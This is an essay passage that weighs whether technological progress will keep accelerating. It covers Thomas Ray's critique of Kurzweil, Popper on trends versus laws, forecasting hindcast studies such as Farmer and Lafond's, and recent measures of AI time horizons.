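The zoologist Thomas Ray, who wrote for the same book, accepts evolution. He became known for Tierra, a program he built around 1990. In it, short pieces of code copied themselves with errors and competed for memory and processor time. Parasites soon appeared that used other programs' copying instructions. This work put Ray in an unusually good position to judge how far evolution carries over to computers.

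In *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, Ray is uncomfortable with treating technology and evolution as one process, and thinks most evolutionary biologists would regard them as quite separate. He grants that Richard Dawkins's idea of memes, ideas that spread and change as genes do, gives Kurzweil some support. Some researchers have learned a good deal about how tools and customs spread by studying culture with evolutionary models. These models also show why technology and life needn't evolve at the same rate. Inventors can combine ideas from unrelated sources, as the Wright brothers did with bicycles and birds, but a cow can't inherit useful traits from a bird. So even if biological evolution had accelerated for four billion years, technology wouldn't necessarily do the same, or vice versa.

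Ray is harsher about the "law of time and chaos", the broader law from which Kurzweil derived his law of accelerating returns. According to this law, important events come further apart as chaos increases and closer together as order increases. Kurzweil treats the growing variety of species as a sign of order, but the growing variety of cell types in a developing embryo as a sign of disorder. Ray suspects that he does this to make the law fit our feeling that years pass faster as we age. Biologists would say that order increases in both cases. On that view, the major events in an embryo's development come further apart as order increases, which contradicts the law.

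He also criticized the claim that evolution draws its variety from the chaos around it. Read literally, the claim suggests that evolution sped up partly because mutations and accidents became more frequent, but Kurzweil gave no evidence that they had.

Most of Ray's chapter, however, is about software. He accepted that computers would match the brain's raw power, but argued that power is useless without organisation, and that "the organizational complexity of software does not march forward according to Moore's law". The number of components on a chip had grown much faster than the complexity of its design. The largest programs of the time had tens of millions of lines, and he doubted that people could manage hundreds of millions. He also thought it hopeless to copy a brain, which works by chemistry, into metal. He preferred to let programs evolve freely in a kind of nature reserve on unused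 parts of the internet, and then look for useful ones, as our ancestors found wheat and chickens.

Digital organisms had never contained more than a few thousand bits of genetic information, about a million times less than the human genome. Ray acknowledged that nobody could yet tell whether evolution in computers would fall short of natural evolution by a little or by ten orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that evolution by itself guarantees rising order. In the new medium Ray had given it, evolution had produced parasites but nothing remotely like the Cambrian explosion.

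Kurzweil gave Ray much the same answer he gave Searle, that he wanted to reproduce what the brain does and not its chemistry. Ray had also said that complex systems were failing at alarming rates. Kurzweil pointed out in *The Singularity Is Near* that software already landed aircraft and ran hospital equipment with very few failures. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. By his own figures, the price-performance of hardware improved six times as fast, so he had conceded Ray's main point but denied that it mattered.

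Neither of them foresaw quite how software would develop. Google's engineers now maintain billions of lines of code. More importantly, programmers train language models rather than writing their abilities line by line or evolving them. During training, a computer gradually adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors. More computing power allows more training, so faster hardware has helped with the software problem far more than Ray expected. This benefit comes from one method that people discovered, and no law of evolution predicted it.

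### Will a successor always arrive?

These criticisms weaken Kurzweil's promise that something will always replace a method that has reached its limit, because evolution doesn't guarantee a replacement. Horseshoe crabs have kept much the same body for hundreds of millions of years, despite any pressure to improve. The criticisms don't affect the figures for computers, small arms or world output, which don't depend on his view of evolution.

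Kurzweil's prediction of accelerating growth also requires more than a series of S-curves. Suppose each method of computing improves performance 100-fold before it levels off, and a new one takes over every 20 years. Average growth is then 26% a year. If the next successor takes 30 years, growth over that period falls to 17%. A law that says only that new methods will eventually appear therefore allows a long slowdown. For growth to accelerate, successors have to arrive sooner each time or bring larger gains.

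Kurzweil's second reason does not depend on biology. He says that as a method nears its limit, pressure builds to replace it and research money goes to possible replacements. This is a sensible account of how companies behave, but funding can't guarantee that a replacement exists or that anyone will want it. World of Weird Things mentions fusion reactors, which researchers had worked on for half a century by 2009, and the ancient steam engine, which found little use while labour was cheap.

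The history of computing is better evidence. Kurzweil counts five methods since the 1890 US census: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each of the four successors went further than the method before it could have gone. If we knew nothing else, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Laplace would give a five in six chance of a fifth success, and a five in nine chance of four more in a row. This is respectable support for expecting one more successor, but much weaker support for expecting them throughout the century.

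Even those odds are generous, since we study computing because new technologies kept successfully replacing old ones there. In passenger travel, by comparison, trains replaced coaches, aircraft overtook trains, and jets replaced propellers, each much faster than the last. A forecaster in 1960 could have plotted these changes as a series of S-curves and expected another. Concorde did fly at twice the speed of sound from 1976, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a replacement, and airliners today are no faster than the Boeing 707 of the late 1950s.

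In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that his law applied to all technology and to any true evolutionary process, and that information technology was merely where one could measure it best. If he limited the law to information technology, he could no longer use evolution in general to explain why it holds, and would have to rely on the record of computers.

The history of computing doesn't show a smooth handover from one method to the next. By Nordhaus's figures, the change to electronics shortened doubling times far more than any later change did. And when clock speeds stalled, rather than switch to a new method, chipmakers kept the old one going, partly by designing chips for particular jobs, such as graphics and AI.

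In 2001 Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. He thought these might be made of carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms that already worked in laboratories. He was partly right about the third dimension, since manufacturers now stack memory cells in hundreds of layers. But processors still use silicon transistors printed with light, as they did in 2001. Engineers at MIT built a working nanotube processor in 2019, but it had about 14,000 transistors, while the largest commercial chips had billions.

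This doesn't refute him, because the old method has lasted longer than he thought and the fifth succession may not be due yet. In the meantime, his own history suggests looking for a new method that already has a market. He told the online discussion in 2002 that the new method generally exists before the old one dies, and he often cites the transistor, which had a strong market in portable radios by about 1960, just as engineers found they could shrink vacuum tubes no further. Carbon nanotubes have no comparable market in computing. Optical technology does, in the links that carry data within large data centres, but for now silicon chips still do most of the calculating.

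## What refuting an explanation does to the trend

Even if Kurzweil were completely wrong about both the mind and evolution, Nordhaus's figures for the price of computing would not change, because he calculated them from the speeds and prices of old machines. But a forecast that computing will keep speeding up would need another justification if it was based on a law of evolution that turns out not to exist.

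"Progress is accelerating" covers two claims, that progress has accelerated and that it will go on accelerating. We can establish past acceleration by measuring the same quantity at several dates, without knowing its cause. World output was about $74 trillion in 2019, for example. If it had always grown by 2% a year, it would have been less than $200,000 in the year 1019, enough to keep fewer than 500 people alive at $400 each per year. Growth must have been much slower for most of the past thousand years, whatever later sped it up.

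Nobody can measure future progress yet, so a forecast of continued acceleration needs either a mechanism or a record of successful extrapolation. A blogger and physicist known as titotal set a similar standard when criticising the model behind AI 2027, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* quotes titotal as wanting models to have "strong conceptual justifications or empirical validation with existing data" before anyone bases decisions on them.

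Some mechanisms that accelerate progress also give reason to expect the acceleration to stop. The online post *METR Time Horizons* reports that AI time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of AI companies' computing budgets. A company can quickly raise that part from 1% to 10%, but raising it tenfold again would use the whole budget. The post could be right about the past speed-up even if the slowdown never comes.

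### An illustrative calculation

The probabilities in this example are invented. Let M be a proposed mechanism, such as better tools speeding up the making of better tools, and suppose someone gives it a probability of 0.6. They think that acceleration will continue with probability 0.7 if M is true and 0.3 if it is false. Overall, the probability of continued acceleration is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

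Critics then persuade them to lower the probability of M to 0.2. The total becomes 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.38. For past acceleration, they rely mainly on measurements, so whether M is true matters much less.

| Acceleration | If M is true | If M is false | Total with M at 0.6 | Total with M at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Continued | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

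The same criticism lowers the total probability of past acceleration by 0.02 and that of continued acceleration by 0.16. Each fall equals the 0.4 drop in the probability of M multiplied by the gap between the first two columns. Even a complete refutation of M would leave past acceleration at 0.85 and continued acceleration at 0.30.

The probability of past acceleration depends more on whether the explanation is true where records are poor and people use a mechanism to fill them in, as in some estimates of ancient population. For smooth acceleration before 1500, probabilities of 0.8 if the explanation is true and 0.5 if it is false might be more reasonable. The criticism would then lower the overall probability from 0.68 to 0.56.

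The calculation also assumes that critics dispute only the mechanism. Some dispute the evidence for the trend, arguing that milestone lists favour the compiler's own time. Anyone who relied on such lists should therefore lower the 0.90 and the 0.85 as well.

Even if M is true, acceleration may not continue. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models a loop in which each generation of AI improves the technology by a constant factor and takes less time than the one before. Growth is superexponential as long as generations keep getting shorter, but some steps, such as developing new chipmaking equipment, take a minimum amount of time. If each generation doubles performance, and generations take 24, 12 and 6 months and then 3 months each from then on, growth rises from 41% a year to a factor of 16 a year and stays there. Later, the technology itself reaches a limit. The mechanism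 works throughout but produces proportional acceleration only at first.

### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that people often mistake trends for laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he named technical progress as one of the trends that encourage this mistake. With a law, the same result follows whenever certain conditions are met, as when a thread of a given strength breaks under a given weight. A trend is a pattern in one stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it.

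One of Popper's examples, quoted in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, is Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production. Popper would not have expected it to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. He advised anyone studying a trend to try to imagine conditions under which it would disappear. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that even people who know some of these conditions can't be sure they have thought of them all. Kremer's feedback between people and ideas depended on richer people having more children, which stopped being true in the twentieth century.

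Popper also argued that no society can predict its own future knowledge, and therefore that nobody can predict any history that depends on new knowledge. His argument is convincing about the content of discoveries but less so about their combined effect. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Hindcasts can help show whether technology is predictable in this way.

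### Wright's law and Moore's law

Two years after the paper on superexponential trends in computing, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well six formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. The data for each technology covered between 10 and 39 years. For each past date, they used the data up to that point to predict later costs, then compared the predictions with the actual costs.

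Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In one comparison, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A typical forecast in that comparison was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about three after twenty.

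One of the six formulas, which combined the two laws, fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. A good fit to past costs therefore can't replace a record of successful forecasts as evidence that a formula predicts well.

Wright's law and Moore's law performed almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year, just as they might under Moore's law. If production then starts to double every 18 months, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall by 14% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 7%. Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to determine which law predicts better when this happens. Their results therefore don't show whether a technology improves faster when its production grows faster,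 which is the main question for someone forecasting acceleration.

The test also made forecasting with Wright's law easier than it really is, because it used the actual production figures for later years, which forecasters would have to predict in practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later study of the same question, also assumes that forecasters know future production.

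### Forecasts that ignore causes

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used no information about production or any other cause. In their model, a technology's cost changes each year by its average percentage plus a random shock, and the effects of the shocks never wear off. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and a forecaster estimates the average from m yearly changes, the typical error t years ahead is

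K × √(t + t²/m),

measured on a logarithmic scale. The t under the root comes from new shocks, and the t²/m from error in the estimated average. With shocks of 10% and five yearly changes to learn from, a forecast 20 years ahead is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. With 33 yearly changes, the factor is about 1.8.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of costs. The errors grew over time as the formula predicted, but they were larger overall than it predicted until Farmer and Lafond adjusted it for similarities between shocks in neighbouring years. Simple extrapolation therefore has a record of success, and forecasters can estimate in advance how large their errors are likely to be.

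For example, Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar panels would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year after 2013. They gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. World market prices have since fallen faster than forecast, to well under 20 cents a watt by 2024, compared with the forecast's implied price of about 27 cents.

The record makes trend forecasts look somewhat more reliable than they are, because Farmer and Lafond kept only 53 of their 66 technologies and dropped those without a statistically significant improvement. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Excluding it makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to do so.

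These hindcasts test a formula in which technologies improve at a constant percentage rate. The MIT News article on the 2013 study described the general form of Moore's law as stating that rates of improvement increase exponentially, but in the formula only the absolute rate does. The studies therefore support forecasts that many technologies will keep accelerating in absolute terms, but not forecasts that their percentage rates of improvement will rise.

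Farmer and Lafond's results even provide a little evidence that doubling times have not generally been shrinking. If they had been, forecasts that assumed a constant rate of progress would have been too pessimistic. Farmer and Lafond found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead, and beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. However, few series were long enough to test such distant forecasts, and they suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less.

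### Sudden advances in electronic components

Progress that looks steady over decades can consist of sudden jumps. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*. They followed the leading products on 29 measures, such as the clock speed of memory chips, and counted any gain of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Of 63 episodes of advance, 49 lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. That share was bound to be high because each period began with a large gain by definition, but the number of one-year episodes also suggests that progress was uneven.

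A burst of progress over a year or two is therefore weak evidence that a technology has begun to accelerate. If performance jumps by 60% every four years, for example, its average growth is about 12% a year, but an observer could see a boom or no growth, depending on which years they look at.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities. They first used each capability's history, then added twenty facts about the products on sale, such as how many manufacturers were competing. The additions made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years tested. Knowing possible causes doesn't necessarily help a forecaster, at least when the causes are hard to measure. The study covers only electronics, and its catalogues don't show how many components people bought or how much they needed better ones.

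### The record of forecasts of acceleration

Forecasts of continued proportional acceleration have a much worse record than forecasts of steady trends. Von Foerster's formula for population failed, as did Kurzweil's 2005 curve for computing, and output since 1960 has fallen behind Roodman's model. These are only a few cases, and people remember famous failures. Nobody has tested accelerating curves on dozens of technologies, the way Nagy and colleagues tested steady ones.

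The recent tests for AI cover very short periods. When Epoch AI compared eight curves in April 2026, it judged them mainly by how well they predicted results up to six months ahead, and never looked more than a year ahead. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an online analysis, fits four curves to METR's results about equally well, but their forecasts differ. With steady exponential growth, AI reaches a time horizon of 125 years in about mid-2032, while an accelerating curve gets there in late 2029 and an S-curve almost never does. The analysis also tries a curve with a mathematical singularity, but the data barely changed the singularity date assumed at the start.

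Some forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Cotra made predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later she thought those about software engineering were much too conservative. This shows that progress was faster than she expected, but not necessarily that it was accelerating, because she could have underestimated a steady rate of growth.

### When evidence is independent

No single record of past acceleration is conclusive, so it matters whether several of them could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a finding is three times as likely if technology has accelerated as if it hasn't. Someone who thinks acceleration is 50% likely should move to 75% after one such finding and to 90% after a second, independent one. If the second only repeats the errors of the first, they should stay at 75%.

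Thousands of hindcasts are less evidence than they seem because their errors are correlated. A forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 and one made in 1981 for the same year have 19 years in common, so if one is badly wrong, the other probably is too. Many of the technologies are also related. Of the 53 that Farmer and Lafond kept, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from one book published in 1972. The series from that book stop just before the price of oil, the raw material for many of the chemicals, roughly quadrupled. With a few more years of data, many forecasts might have failed together.

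Two trends can also share a cause. Farmer and Lafond regard progress in hard drives as independent of progress in transistors because it depends on different physics, but they note that the two technologies are linked because computers need both. If demand for computers sped up progress in both, each acceleration would be real, but the two would not be independent evidence of how widespread acceleration has been.

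The long records for computing, small arms and world output are fairly independent because they come from different sources and have different main weaknesses: the choice of a successful technology, the weights in an index, or guesses about ancient populations. All three show faster growth in the twentieth century than in the eighteenth, so together they support past acceleration better than any one does alone. Computing sped up most around the 1940s and small arms perhaps a century earlier, so the records don't point to a single curve. The AI measures that show acceleration are less independent because they rely heavily on mathematics and programming.

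### A claim too vague to fail

Anyone who gives up Kurzweil's mechanism, dates and theories no longer has to answer criticism of them, but may be left with a claim too vague to test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper held that scientific theories make predictions that future observations might show to be false. "Technology improves faster and faster" makes no such prediction until someone names a measure, a period and a kind of acceleration. Otherwise, its defenders can switch to AI chips when progress in processors slows, to absolute yearly gains when percentage growth is steady, and to the past 10,000 years when the past decade is disappointing.

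Mathematical definitions can be too permissive as well. *Jolting Technologies* (2025) proposes that AI grows superexponentially, which it defines as having a positive third derivative, meaning that yearly gains increase by more each year. The definition is meant to exclude ordinary exponential growth, but the third derivative of e^(kt) is k³e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is. Even t³ meets the definition, with a third derivative of 6, although its yearly growth rate falls from 700% between years 1 and 2 to 33% between years 10 and 11. Meeting this definition therefore doesn't establish that the percentage growth rate is rising.

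*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself and lists the data needed to check it. Meeting the condition depends partly on whether, as algorithms improve, each further 1% gain in their efficiency raises capability by the same percentage as before. The best guess in the paper is that it does, based on how capability has risen with training computation, but there are no direct estimates. If researchers found that the gains were shrinking, acceleration by this mechanism would become less likely.

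Changing a claim after a failed prediction can be legitimate. The philosopher Imre Lakatos pointed out that if astronomers had not found Neptune where Newton's physics predicted, they would have kept the physics and blamed something else, such as the Earth's atmosphere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper came to accept such changes unless they served only to save a theory from refutation. By this standard, people can reasonably drop the date 2045 and keep the claim that technology is accelerating, as long as they say what would prove them wrong. The table lists some findings that could disprove proportional acceleration.

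| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Computing improved faster after 1940 than before | Better early records show that performance per dollar was already doubling every two years or so |
| Technology in general is still accelerating | By 2036, most of the 28 domains that Magee and colleagues measured improve no faster than before, and productivity growth has not risen |
| AI is still accelerating | Time horizons take at least as long to double in 2028 as in 2026 |
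| AI is speeding up its own development more and more | Repeated assessments like METR's at Anthropic find that AI's contribution has stopped growing |

The evidence already makes the first of these results very unlikely, while the other three could easily happen. Absolute acceleration is much harder to refute. A technology that improves by 3% one year and 2.95% the next still gains more in the second year, so its growth rate could decline slowly for decades before its yearly gains shrank.
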